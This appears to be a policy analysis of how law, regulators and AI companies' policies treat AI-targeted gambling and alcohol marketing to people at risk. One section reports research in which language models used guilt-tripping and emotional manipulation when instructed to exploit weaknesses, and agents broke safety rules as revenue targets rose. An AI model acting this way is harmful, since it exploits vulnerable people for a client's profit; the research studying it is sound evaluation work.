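The Act uses an EU definition of disability that covers long-term mental impairments which, together with other barriers, may hinder a person's full participation in society. Psychiatrists recognise gambling disorder and alcohol dependence as mental disorders, so severe and lasting cases could qualify. The definition does not exclude addiction, whereas the Americans with Disabilities Act expressly excludes compulsive gambling.

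Debt may be easier to rely on, because the guidelines accept that over-indebtedness, even if temporary, can be a specific economic situation. The casino could reply that its model exploited the man's compulsion and not his debt, but the two would be hard to separate, since a man who needs money to pay off gambling debts has an extra reason to chase his losses.

The Act gives the least protection to the last customer, who has recovered from her addiction. It better protects people whose addiction has already ruined them financially. A free bet could do her serious harm, but she is not poor, and a court may not consider her disabled.

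The other requirements are easier to meet. The casino need not have intended to exploit anyone, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objective. It can therefore apply when a model trained only to increase revenue finds people at risk without being told to. The casino would certainly cite the Act's preamble, which states that common and legitimate advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves if they comply with the law. DraftKings' Lori Kalani has already argued that her company's tools were ordinary.

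The casino's own uplift scores could be evidence of distortion, because they estimate how much a promotion will change someone's behaviour. A high score would not be enough without evidence that the offer exploited the person's vulnerability, since every advert is meant to change behaviour. But unlike the neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), Article 5(1)(b) does not expressly require proof that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

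Under the guidelines, significant harm can be financial or psychological, and small harms can add up. A single €20 bonus is unlikely to cause significant harm, but fifty bonuses sent to someone who is gambling away their rent money could, particularly as the regulator would only have to show that harm was reasonably likely. If the casino had withheld bonuses from a random group of customers, the difference in losses and self-exclusions between that group and the customers who received them would be the best evidence available.

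Article 5(1)(b) could therefore cover some of the worst cases, but it doesn't fit addiction in general well. The obvious amendment would add addiction, including past addiction, to the list. Germany's 2021 State Treaty on gambling similarly bans gambling adverts to at-risk groups, including people who have previously had a gambling addiction, according to InfoNegocios Miami's *Gambling Act review*. A company can check whether someone has self-excluded, but it may be unable to identify someone who recovered without doing so.

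### Sensitive data and the Digital Services Act

Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, including data about health, even if the person consents. Article 28(2) bans adverts based on profiling that uses any of a person's personal data if the platform is reasonably certain that the person is under 18.

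Targeting an advert at someone because they joined a support group for problem gamblers should therefore be illegal. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to, after campaigners complained that the groups could reveal sensitive facts.

It is less clear whether ordinary betting data counts as health data. A "sports betting" tag doesn't reveal anything about most people's health, but a long record of chasing losses might. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data because they probably revealed something about the customer's health, even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else. A lawyer could make the same argument about gambling records that point to a disorder, as the gambler suing Sky Betting and Gaming has done under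 British law. The argument isn't needed when the user is 16, because the platform only has to know the user's age.

These rules also apply only to platforms. A casino that emails its own customers is not presenting adverts on an online platform, so Article 26(3) does not cover its promotion model. General data protection law does cover it, but a customer's explicit consent can make the use of health data lawful.

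The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of this gap. In a 2024 review of consumer law, the Commission identified a problem with personalised marketing that exploits people's financial difficulties or negative mental states. It then scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on the law, which usually takes years. A useful version would cover direct marketing as well as platforms and would not limit vulnerability to the AI Act's three grounds.

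### American bills and the Massachusetts rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5(1)(b). The main proposal is the SAFE Bet Act, which Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko reintroduced in March 2025. The bill would ban sports betting companies from using AI to track an individual's bets, target offers at individuals, or create products such as microbets. It would also ban betting adverts during live sport and require checks on whether customers can afford large bets. Blumenthal and Tonko have since questioned FanDuel and DraftKings about their VIP schemes.

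In September 2026, *Online Gambling Ads a Monster to Regulate, But It Can Be Done* (Pempus, 2026) still listed it among the strongest federal proposals, along with the much narrower GAME Act, which concerns betting adverts aimed at minors. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The AI clause would be much easier to enforce than the European ban, because a regulator would only have to show that the company used AI to aim an offer at a customer. That should be clear from the company's own technical documents. The regulator would not have to prove that the customer was vulnerable, or that the offer distorted her behaviour or harmed her.

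The clause also has weaknesses. The bill covers sports betting, but DraftKings reportedly built its first elasticity model for its online casino. A company could replace its model with simple rules and say it no longer used AI. A ban on tracking also needs a clear exception for tools used to detect harm, such as FanDuel's check on unusual deposits.

Such an exception could be challenged in court. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing without the doctors' consent. Vermont had let other people use the same records for other purposes, and the court held that singling out marketing violated the First Amendment. A law that let a gambling company's safeguarding team use betting records but barred its marketing team from doing so would face a similar challenge. The government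 could argue, with good reason, that a person with a gambling disorder is easier to exploit than an experienced professional such as a doctor, but a judge might not accept this.

States license gambling companies and can therefore regulate them without waiting for Congress. In 2023, Massachusetts adopted rules that bar sports betting companies from using customers' data to promote bets or offers based on a period of inactivity or on a customer's actual or predicted income or medical condition. The rules also forbid companies from using algorithms known or reasonably expected to make a betting platform more addictive.

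The rule on inactivity is the easiest to check. If a customer stops betting and receives a "we miss you" offer ten days later, the dates of the last bet and the message are strong evidence of a breach. Proving that an algorithm makes a platform more addictive would require an experiment or access to the model. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission ordered a review of licensed companies' use of AI after the reports about DraftKings. It should ask whether an elasticity score uses the number of days since a customer's last bet, because a model could then produce the banned kind of offer even if nobody programmed it to target inactive customers. The state has not legalised online casinos, so these rules would not cover the casino model.

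### What British gambling companies already have to do

Since May 2025 the Gambling Commission has required gambling companies to let customers choose which products they want marketing about and how they want to receive it. Someone who bets on football can accept emails about betting while refusing all texts and all casino offers. This should reduce cross-selling, such as using free spins to draw football bettors into online slots.

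A consent requirement gives less protection to someone who wants the offers because of an addiction. RTM, the gambler in the Sky Betting case, clicked through the choices put in front of him, and he might have clicked through extra consent boxes too.

A second licence rule suits his case better. Since 2023, online gambling companies have had to stop marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm, and prevent them from taking up new bonuses. The rule applies whatever the customer has agreed to. In principle, it requires the filter that two former DraftKings employees said they were told not to build. But each company defines "strong indicators" for itself, and a company that sets a high threshold will lose less revenue.

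The Commission could fix this by setting a minimum list of indicators, such as repeated deposits late at night after losses. It could also ask each company what share of its bonuses went to customers who self-excluded within three months of receiving them. A high share would suggest that the company's indicators were failing to identify customers at risk.

### The case for a wider ban

In September 2026 a House of Lords committee concluded that targeted rules were not enough. It called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising that would exempt adverts at racecourses and greyhound tracks, and for a review of whether the ban should include lotteries. The committee noted that before the Gambling Act 2005, only bingo, football pools and lotteries could advertise on television and radio (UK Parliament, *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report*, 2026). The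 industry now spends over £1 billion a year on advertising.

Evans (2026) reported in *House of Lords committee urges near-total ban on gambling advertising* that the committee wanted the Gambling Commission to replace the ASA as the main regulator of gambling adverts if the government would not accept a ban. The ASA had told the committee that having two regulators provides "complementary expertise". The search rulings partly support the ASA, because it dealt sensibly with adverts that anyone could see. But the committee has the better case on promotions based on a customer's history, because the Commission can demand records from the companies it licenses.

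The government rejected the ban in November. According to *UK rejects Lords' call for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026), it argued that a ban would be poorly targeted at the people most at risk and might make it harder for customers to recognise illegal companies. But it agreed to look for a way to close a gap in the 2005 Act that limits ministers' powers over online gambling adverts.

The first of these reasons is weak because a ban that applies to everyone would still affect some people more than others. If marketing raises people's stakes by a similar proportion, those who stake the most would benefit most from a ban. They would benefit even more if companies and platforms currently send them more adverts than other people. The government's argument would be stronger if a narrower rule could protect the same people, but the government would first have to identify them.

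How far a "comprehensive" advertising ban reaches depends on what it counts as advertising. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026) discusses direct marketing separately, including options to ban it or restrict it to members of VIP schemes. The VIP option would spare most customers but let companies keep writing to many of their biggest spenders. A ban on television and online adverts that exempted emails would also leave a model like DraftKings' unaffected, and might free up money for it.

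### What happened when countries restricted advertising

A 2020 Spanish decree banned promotions aimed at new customers and restricted the advertising of bonuses. *Regulatory Whack-a-mole* (Torrance, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and reports from 13 jurisdictions and found the clearest effects on behaviour in Spain. One study of the Spanish market from 2013 to 2023 found a lasting fall in new accounts and in the total amount bet. *Sports sponsorship, gambling bans, and regulatory compliance* puts the falls at 263,000 accounts and €216 million.

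But the number of active accounts and the amount deposited did not change. The link between companies' spending on bonuses and customers' deposits seems to have become stronger after the decree, and Torrance and colleagues suggest that companies switched from attracting new customers to keeping or reactivating old ones. The decree may have prevented some people from developing a gambling problem, but it may also have made things worse for people who already had one by giving companies more reason to market to them.

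Spain's decree took effect during the pandemic, which also changed gambling, and a time series from one country cannot fully separate the two effects. Spain's Supreme Court has since struck down parts of the decree.

A Dutch ban on targeting gambling adverts at people aged 18 to 23 shows how such a rule can work when the protected trait is visible. Since 2023, Dutch gambling companies have had to show that at least 95% of the people their online adverts reach are 24 or over. Researchers checked adverts on Meta's platforms using the public advert library that the Digital Services Act requires. Compliance was 92.7% among companies with online licences and 70.2% among those licensed for physical premises. Companies that explained their breaches blamed the default minimum age in Meta's automated tools, which they had not changed. The same check is impossible for addiction, because the library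 gives the ages of the people reached but no information about their gambling.

Gambling companies have kept promoting themselves despite near-total advertising bans. In Italy, which banned gambling adverts in 2019, companies created lookalike brands such as "LeoVegas.news" and kept their names visible at football matches. Belgium's 2023 ban had exemptions and long transition periods, and companies moved money into podcasts and their own media channels. Italian politicians have considered reopening sports sponsorship in return for a levy on betting revenue, according to *Between fiscal returns and social harm*.

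Torrance and colleagues conclude that countries need comprehensive laws, as they did for tobacco. They may be right, but their evidence is stronger on the failings of partial rules than on the success of bans. Neither Italy nor Belgium has produced data on whether its ban reduced harm. A comparison of 30 European jurisdictions found less disordered gambling where there were more restrictions on online adverts, but no such link for bans specifically. That result is weak evidence against bans, because few countries have one and some may have introduced it in response to a serious problem.

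### Would a ban push gamblers to unlicensed sites?

Gambling companies argue that an advertising ban would help illegal competitors, and they have disputed the Lords' evidence on this point (Bjoerck, 2026, *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call*). Adverts tell people which companies are licensed, and a gambler who no longer receives bonuses from a licensed site might look for them on an unlicensed one. This would leave a person at risk worse off, because an unlicensed site may ignore self-exclusion and refuse to pay out winnings.

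Bans on gambling advertising and bonuses could plausibly push people to unlicensed sites, but there is little evidence of how many move. In an Australian study, almost half of 20 young adults said they had used sign-up offers, which are banned in Australia, and the researchers thought the offers probably came from offshore sites. This is a warning about bans on bonuses, but 20 interviews cannot show how common the practice is. Torrance and colleagues report no study that counted how many people moved to unlicensed sites after an advertising ban.

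In 2022, the streaming platform Twitch banned streams featuring unlicensed gambling sites. The streamers targeted by the ban ran 63% fewer gambling streams a week, but visits to the sites did not meaningfully decline, probably because regular gamblers already knew the addresses. This suggests that removing promotion of unlicensed sites will not be enough to keep people away from them.

The Lords committee was unconvinced that a ban would displace customers. Some opponents of a complete ban have also doubted this. According to recommendations to the government published by the law firm Harris Hagan, a complete ban would be inappropriate, but the evidence linking advertising to harm is "much stronger" than the evidence for displacement.

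A ban could be worthwhile even if it led some people to move to unlicensed gambling sites. Suppose ten people at risk gambled less because of the ban and two others moved to an unlicensed site. The ban would still do more good than harm if the move hurt each of those two less than five times as much as the ban helped each of the ten. Nobody has measured how many people would respond in each way, so a government that introduced a ban should track spending at licensed and unlicensed sites through consenting customers' bank records, starting before the ban took effect.

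The licensed and unlicensed markets are also less separate than the objection implies. A report quoted in SBC News' *uk betting advertising under pressure again* (2026) said that some unlicensed companies are subsidiaries of licensed ones, and that licensed technology suppliers sell them software. Regulators could therefore make cutting these ties a condition of holding a licence. According to the House of Lords Library, the British government has set up a taskforce on illegal gambling and is consulting on a ban on advertising and sponsorship deals involving unlicensed companies. Action against unlicensed companies would be worthwhile with or without a wider ban, because people who have excluded themselves from every licensed site can still see adverts for unlicensed ones.

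## What AI companies allow and what tests of their models show

A gambling or alcohol company can now use a general-purpose AI model to write its promotions or help choose who receives them, and some AI companies sell adverts in their chatbots. An AI company can set limits on the adverts in its chatbot, what customers may do with its model, and how the model responds. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has strict rules on adverts, but the rules for customers are vaguer. Nobody appears to have tested whether models will market gambling or alcohol to people at risk.

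### Adverts in chatbots

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, ban adverts for casinos, sports betting, lotteries, poker sites with cash prizes, alcohol, tobacco, vapes and cannabis. The ban covers the page an advert links to, so an advert for food delivery cannot lead to a page selling alcohol. A casino resort may advertise a hotel stay if gambling is not the focus. OpenAI may also accept adverts for digital games without real-money wagering or cash prizes, which could include casino-style games and games that sell randomised prizes. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* also exclude online casinos and sportsbooks from its shopping features.

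The ban protects people at risk without OpenAI having to identify them. This matters because ChatGPT chooses adverts in much the same way as Facebook. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system selects adverts by "expected relevance and outcomes", using the current conversation and, if the user has personalisation on, signals from their wider use of ChatGPT. Advertisers can also describe the conversations that suit their product, but the system does not treat these descriptions as exact keywords. Loose matching of this kind showed British betting adverts to people searching for self-exclusion, and it could do the same in ChatGPT if OpenAI accepted betting adverts.

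OpenAI also limits where adverts for other products appear. It shows none in conversations about gambling. Its rule on alcohol is narrower, covering only requests for instructions or promotion related to drinking, so it does not apply to a man who asks how to get through a weekend without a drink. Separate exclusions for sensitive health conditions and personal vulnerability should cover him if he says he is dependent on alcohol, but he may see adverts if he only asks for ideas for alcohol-free drinks.

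These placement rules apply to each conversation separately. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT on Monday that she has lost her rent on online slots, then starts a new chat about meal planning on Tuesday. Monday's chat should contain no adverts, but Tuesday's could contain one for a personal loan, because OpenAI lets approved American lenders advertise. The ad policies do not rule out using Monday's chat to help choose that advert. If she knows about the setting, she can switch off personalisation, and OpenAI will then use only the current chat to choose adverts.

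OpenAI has already loosened its rules on where adverts can appear in ChatGPT. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* said that adverts could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. In April 2026, OpenAI stopped blocking adverts by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, though it still excludes them from sensitive conversations. It describes gambling and alcohol adverts as "currently disallowed" and expects to accept more categories over time. Gambling companies spend heavily on advertising, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to reconsider its ban on gambling adverts.

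OpenAI's automated systems, including language models, review adverts and the pages they link to before the adverts run, and pass some cases to human reviewers. The *Advertising Terms* (2026) also allow OpenAI to remove adverts and suspend advertisers. OpenAI gives no figures in either document for how many banned adverts get through or how often an allowed advert appears in the wrong conversation.

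Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no adverts. During the Super Bowl, the day before OpenAI's test began, it mocked the idea of adverts in chatbots. Its policy protects people while they are using Claude, but does not stop a gambling company from using Claude to write adverts that run elsewhere.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise adverts on Facebook and Instagram. It said it would exclude conversations about health, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, and trade union membership. The list did not include gambling or alcohol. A request for help with a gambling addiction might count as health, but a question about tonight's betting odds probably would not, even though it could help a betting company target adverts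 at someone who has just relapsed.

### What customers may use a model for

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) list "real money gambling" among forbidden uses. The October 2025 version had the same ban, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change to it. The phrase appears in a list with weapons and illicit goods, which suggests that OpenAI takes the ban seriously, but OpenAI does not define the phrase. The ban could stop a licensed casino from using the model for any of its business, including an email about a free bet, or it could only forbid placing bets or running casino games through the model.

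There is no similar ban for alcohol. OpenAI forbids promoting age-restricted goods to minors, but an adult with a drinking problem is protected only by a general rule against using its services "to exploit people's vulnerabilities". This rule protects people at risk better than any other clause in the policies, because it covers every product and applies even when the marketing is not deceptive.

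OpenAI also forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. Read literally, this rule could prohibit a score like the one DraftKings reportedly used to choose who received promotions. It could also prohibit a model used to identify gamblers who need help, because needing help is an even more sensitive attribute. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, so a safeguarding team could ask for one.

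Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not exclude any industry. It bans "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals", for example because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The EU's AI Act has almost the same list, but Anthropic's only gives examples, so unlike the Act's it leaves room for addiction. Another clause in Anthropic's policy bans products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions. An accurate email offering a £10 free bet contains no obvious trick, so Anthropic would have to decide whether sending it to someone who is chasing losses is abusive.

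Anthropic requires a qualified person to review certain high-risk decisions, such as a bank using Claude to decide whether to cut a customer's credit limit, but not marketing decisions, such as a casino using Claude to decide who gets free bets. Anthropic also restricts tracking people's online activity unless they have consented. The gambler who sued Sky Betting and Gaming had ticked the consent boxes, so a rule based on consent might not have protected him.

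Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention gambling, alcohol or the exploitation of vulnerable people. The closest clauses concern fraud, illegal activity and tracking people without their consent. A lawful free-bet email to a customer who has agreed to marketing would not break any of them.

The table shows how the wording seems to apply to four tasks, assuming the company is licensed and its customers have agreed to marketing.

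| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a free-bet email for all customers | Barred if the gambling ban covers marketing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write a free-bet email for people trying to quit | Barred | Probably barred as abusive | No clause clearly applies |
| Choose the heaviest buyers of wine for a discount | Unclear | Unclear | No clause clearly applies |
| Find gamblers who may need help | Possibly barred as profiling | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

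Little is known about how the companies enforce these rules on gambling or alcohol marketing. Anthropic monitors use of its models and can warn, limit or remove a customer. OpenAI also monitors use and lets customers appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes enforcement by a mix of automated systems and human review. None of them gives examples or figures for this kind of marketing.

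Even an AI company that tried hard would find it difficult to enforce its rules. The second task in the table is easy to recognise because it says that the customers are trying to quit. A real marketing manager would be more likely to ask for "a friendly message to customers we haven't seen for ten days". The AI company would see an ordinary request, because the evidence that some of these people had stopped on purpose would be in the casino's records.

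The policies also do not cover prediction models that a gambling company builds without an AI company's help. DraftKings' data scientists reportedly trained their models on the company's own records. If they had asked ChatGPT or Claude to write the code, the policies would have applied, but code that predicts who will respond to a promotion looks much the same for a casino as for a shoe retailer.

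### Whether models will manipulate people

If a policy is vague or hard to enforce, the model's own behaviour matters more. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would refuse to persuade people by unethical means, using 472 tasks with harmful goals and 100 with neutral ones. The harmful tasks covered six topics, including marketing, finance and health. Those on health included manipulating people's efforts to recover from addiction, which is the closest any of these tests comes to marketing gambling to someone who is trying to stop.

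Each of the eight models talked to GPT-4o, which played the target, for up to 15 turns. People checked whether the model had refused, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the model's use of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, while the small open model Mistral-7B accepted most of the harmful tasks. But when Claude accepted a task, it used the tactics heavily. Comparing the tactics scores is a little unfair, because each model's score covered only the tasks it had accepted, and Claude had accepted a different set from the others.

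When Claude knew the target's weaknesses, its score for manipulative emotional appeals on the neutral tasks rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. This is the most relevant result, but the prompt gave the model a list of tactics and told it to choose among them using the person's "weaknesses and vulnerabilities". The experiment therefore shows that these models would exploit weaknesses when told to, not that they would do so unprompted. A casino could write a similar prompt. All eight models have since been superseded, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

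For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to discuss public policy, finance or health. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since superseded, a hidden goal. In some conversations they told it to pursue the goal with manipulative techniques, and in others they told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to the model.

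In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Even at the lower rate, a customer who receives a long series of messages could get several manipulative ones.

The finance experiment is the most relevant to gambling. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small real bonus on their choice, believing that they might double it, keep it or lose half. People who had talked to Gemini were more likely to stake their bonus than people who had read the cards. The manipulative version and the other version did not differ significantly in this effect. In the health experiment, on invented food supplements, neither version made people significantly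 more likely to spend their bonus.

Manipulative language is therefore a poor guide to how much a model changes what people do. A betting company's chatbot could avoid every listed manipulative technique and still persuade a customer to deposit more money. Anthropic's clause on manipulative techniques might not cover this, but OpenAI's clause on exploiting vulnerabilities could. The participants were ordinary online volunteers, and the researchers did not test whether people with a gambling problem responded more strongly.

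*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, covered 13 models and 1,000 scenarios, 200 of which involved advice to consumers. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also scored the conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation tactics, for a maximum of 150. The four models with average totals above 30 were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.4 was about as capable as those four but scored lower, so a more capable model is not necessarily more manipulative.

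Yue and colleagues then gave two of the models goals a marketer might set, such as steering the user towards a particular option or keeping the conversation going. DeepSeek-V3.2 encouraged more dependence (up 0.70 points) and used more emotional blackmail (up 0.36). When the researchers told it to respect the user's autonomy instead, these scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither instruction had much effect on how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. This suggests that training can make a model less sensitive to a bad instruction, but a simulated user has no cravings and no money at stake. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

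These tests mostly concern what a model says to one person. A model working as an agent could run a whole campaign, choosing the customers, writing the offers and checking the results against a sales target. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents in simulated economic settings and found that every model broke safety rules at least some of the time. Some models followed the rules at first but began to break them as their performance targets rose. A casino that raised its agent's revenue target every month would create similar pressure.

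### The missing test on gambling and alcohol

There appears to be no published test of whether a model will market gambling or alcohol to people at risk when asked. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) includes 202 breaches of gambling advertising rules and 129 of alcohol advertising rules. These breaches concern the content of adverts, but who receives an advert may matter more.

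Researchers could cheaply test whether a model targets people at risk. They could invent 100 casino customers, 20 of whom show signs of vulnerability, and ask the model to choose 20 people to receive a free bet to bring in the most revenue. A random choice would include about four people at risk. If the model chose 12, it would be singling them out, as choosing customers by a sales forecast might also do.

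The researchers should run the test once with customer notes such as "says he is trying to stop", and once with only the times and amounts of deposits. A model might refuse the first version and carry out the second because it recognises the words but not the pattern. To check this, the researchers could show it the same deposits and ask which customers might need help. If it identified them correctly but had still sent them free bets when asked to raise revenue, the problem would not be an inability to recognise them. The researchers should also ask for an ordinary offer to casual players, because a model that refused all casino marketing would pass the other tests without having noticed anyone at risk.

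## Should an AI model refuse or limit this work?

AI companies' usage policies leave most gambling and alcohol marketing open, so a lot depends on how a model responds to each request. It can refuse, ask a question, help on conditions, or simply help. The case for refusing rests on three premises:

1. The work foreseeably harms people who cannot easily resist it.
2. The model contributes to that harm.
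3. The fact that the work is legal does not excuse the contribution.

Together, these premises give a model a reason to refuse, though it may have a better reason to help if the same work also protects people. Marketing experiments give the first premise some support, because direct marketing does seem to make people bet more. They provide much less evidence about who can resist it, and to answer that we need an account of what separates manipulation from ordinary selling.

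### What makes an offer manipulative

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion offers reasons openly and coercion takes away the alternatives, while manipulation leaves the alternatives in place and steers the choice without the person noticing.

A free-bet email looks like persuasion because it is plainly an advert, but the recipient cannot see how the casino targeted it. A man who gets one at 2am does not know that the casino chose that hour because he tends to deposit after losing. One way to test such an email is to ask whether the casino would still send it with an explanation of the timing included.

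This definition doesn't fully cover addiction. RTM, the gambler who sued Sky Betting and Gaming, may have craved the marketing. Someone in that state could read a full and honest explanation of why the casino had picked him and still take the bet, because the explanation would not make him better able to resist.

Akbulut and colleagues use a definition that fits his case better, because it covers any deliberate attempt to bypass or weaken a person's ability to reason. They also distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone attempts manipulation, even if it fails, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person changes their mind or behaviour and is worse off for it. A plain, truthful offer sent to someone in recovery may involve very little process harm but a great deal of outcome harm.

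Sellers have long exploited biases that most people share, such as the pull of a price ending in 99 cents. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), law professor Ryan Calo argued that companies with enough data can find out when a particular customer is weak. He imagined someone trying to avoid snacks who gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop just when he is least able to resist.

Natali Helberger and her colleagues argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022) that all consumers are digitally vulnerable, because the company designs the app, holds the data and can keep experimenting until something works. If they are right, a limit on how often a company may send offers should cover everyone, whether or not they have a diagnosis. The idea is less useful for deciding whom to leave off a mailing list, because although everyone may be open to exploitation, a problem gambler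 who gives in might lose far more than a casual player.

### A beer slogan and a win-back email

Six requests show how much the answer varies. They differ in what the model can find out:

| Request | What the model can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| A beer slogan | The product and the tone the brewer wants | Who will see the slogan |
| An email to win back lapsed casino customers | That everyone on the list has stopped | Why each person stopped |
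| Code for an uplift model on deposit records | Column names and perhaps some sample rows | Who will score highest and what the company will send them |
| A list of people who deposit at night after losses | The vulnerability signal itself | What the list is for, unless the user explains |
| A suppression list built from the same signal | The signal and the stated purpose | Whether the company will keep to that purpose |
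| An agent told to raise betting revenue | Customer records and the results of each campaign | Customers' lives outside those records |

The request for a beer slogan is easy to allow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response provides the plan, and the disapproved one starts with ethical questions. A beer slogan is a smaller contribution to a less deadly product. Heavy drinkers account for much of the alcohol industry's revenue, so some of the profit from any beer advert comes from them, but a slogan does not target them specifically.

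If a brewer asks for a slogan for its cans, the model should write it. Refusing would annoy the brewer without protecting anyone. Asking who will see the slogan would be little better, because it will go on every can. The model should avoid lines like "one won't hurt", which got a drinks company into trouble in Britain during Dry January.

The win-back email is a harder case because everyone on the list has stopped gambling with the casino. Suppose a casino emails 10,000 lapsed customers, 300 of whom stopped because gambling was hurting them, and one in ten of those 300 returns. The email would cause 30 relapses, even though most people delete it. If 100 of the 300 had formally self-excluded and the casino removed them from the list, it would still cause about 20.

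Refusing to write the email would not prevent these relapses, because the casino can write it itself. The model would do better to ask whether the mailing list leaves out people who self-excluded, set a deposit limit or closed their account because of gambling. A dishonest marketer will say yes regardless, but a busy one may never have thought to remove these people.

The model could then help if the casino agreed to send one email instead of a series, with no free bet or countdown and an obvious link for stopping all marketing. The casino would also have to leave out the customers who used to spend the most. Casinos will resist this last condition, but it is probably the most useful, because it excludes many of the people who quit without telling anybody.

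The model could also decline to tailor each email to the recipient's history, though the benefit is uncertain. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages that AI matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

If the marketer answers that nobody has filtered the list and nobody will, the model should decline to write the email, because the company intends to ignore the main risk.

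### Code for an uplift model

The request for uplift code might not mention gambling, but column names such as "stake" and "deposit" would usually reveal the industry. The model can therefore predict that some people at risk may score highly, though it cannot identify them. Helping without conditions would give the casino something close to DraftKings' elasticity score.

The simplest condition is that the code must drop customers who have self-excluded, taken a timeout or set a limit before it ranks the rest. This misses everyone who is in trouble but has taken none of these steps.

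A casino can limit how often it sends each customer a bonus without knowing who is at risk. If it sends bonuses every week to the customers it ranks highest, a woman who is always at the top gets 52 a year. A cap of one a month reduces that to 12, whatever her reasons for responding. The casino will probably send the other 40 to people lower in the ranking, some of whom may also be at risk, but the cap prevents any one person from getting so many.

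The third condition puts a measure of harm into the objective, so that the company sends a bonus only if

uplift − cost − (λ × added harm) > 0

Added harm is how much the bonus raises the customer's chance of coming to harm. Lambda (λ) is the monetary cost the company assigns to one customer coming to harm.

In the invented casino used earlier to explain uplift, each bonus cost $20, and the uplift was $150 for people at risk and $45 for keen players. Suppose a bonus raises the chance of harm by 4 percentage points for a person at risk and by 0.2 points for a keen player. If λ is $5,000, the person at risk scores 150 − 20 − 200, or −$70, and gets no bonus, while the keen player scores 45 − 20 − 10, or $15, and gets one. But if λ is $1,000, the person at risk scores 150 − 20 − 40, or $90, and gets the bonus.

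A company could therefore choose a small λ, change almost nothing, and truthfully tell a regulator that its system takes harm into account.

Self-exclusion is a risky measure of harm, even though the company already records it. A bonus might persuade a woman who was about to self-exclude to keep playing, and the formula would count this as harm avoided and favour sending her more bonuses. A combination of cancelled withdrawals, late-night deposits and losses far above the person's usual level would be safer. The company would also have to withhold bonuses from a random group of customers to learn how much harm the bonuses add.

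The model should write the exclusions and the cap into the code by default, offer to add the harm measure, and explain all of this to the user. The user can easily delete those lines, but a regulator can then ask whoever decided to delete them why they did so. The model should not hide the exclusions in the code or deliberately do poor work, because companies that can't trust it would stop using it for protective work too.

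### The same signal used to sell and to protect

The fourth request is for a list of everyone who deposited between midnight and 5am within an hour of a loss. The list could include a nurse who bets after a late shift, but the rule comes close to describing people who chase their losses. If the company wants the list for promotions, the model should refuse, because adding conditions wouldn't make the request acceptable. A cap would only mean fewer offers to people chosen for being in trouble, and excluding people at risk would remove the people the company was asking for.

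Users often won't say what the list is for. It is then much better for the model to ask than to refuse, because a safeguarding team needs to run the same query. In the fifth request, the company uses that query to take these people off its mailing lists rather than to market to them.

OpenAI's 2025 spec makes a similar distinction for shoplifting. A model should refuse to give tips on getting away with it but should give a shopkeeper tips on preventing it, even though a thief could misuse them. OpenAI treats that as misuse by a person, which it can punish by acting against the account. Anthropic also distinguishes by purpose when it bans using its models in systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

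A marketing team could pretend to be a safeguarding team, and the model would probably not find out. Refusing both teams would still be worse, because the marketing team has other ways to write a database query and a small casino's safeguarding officer may not.

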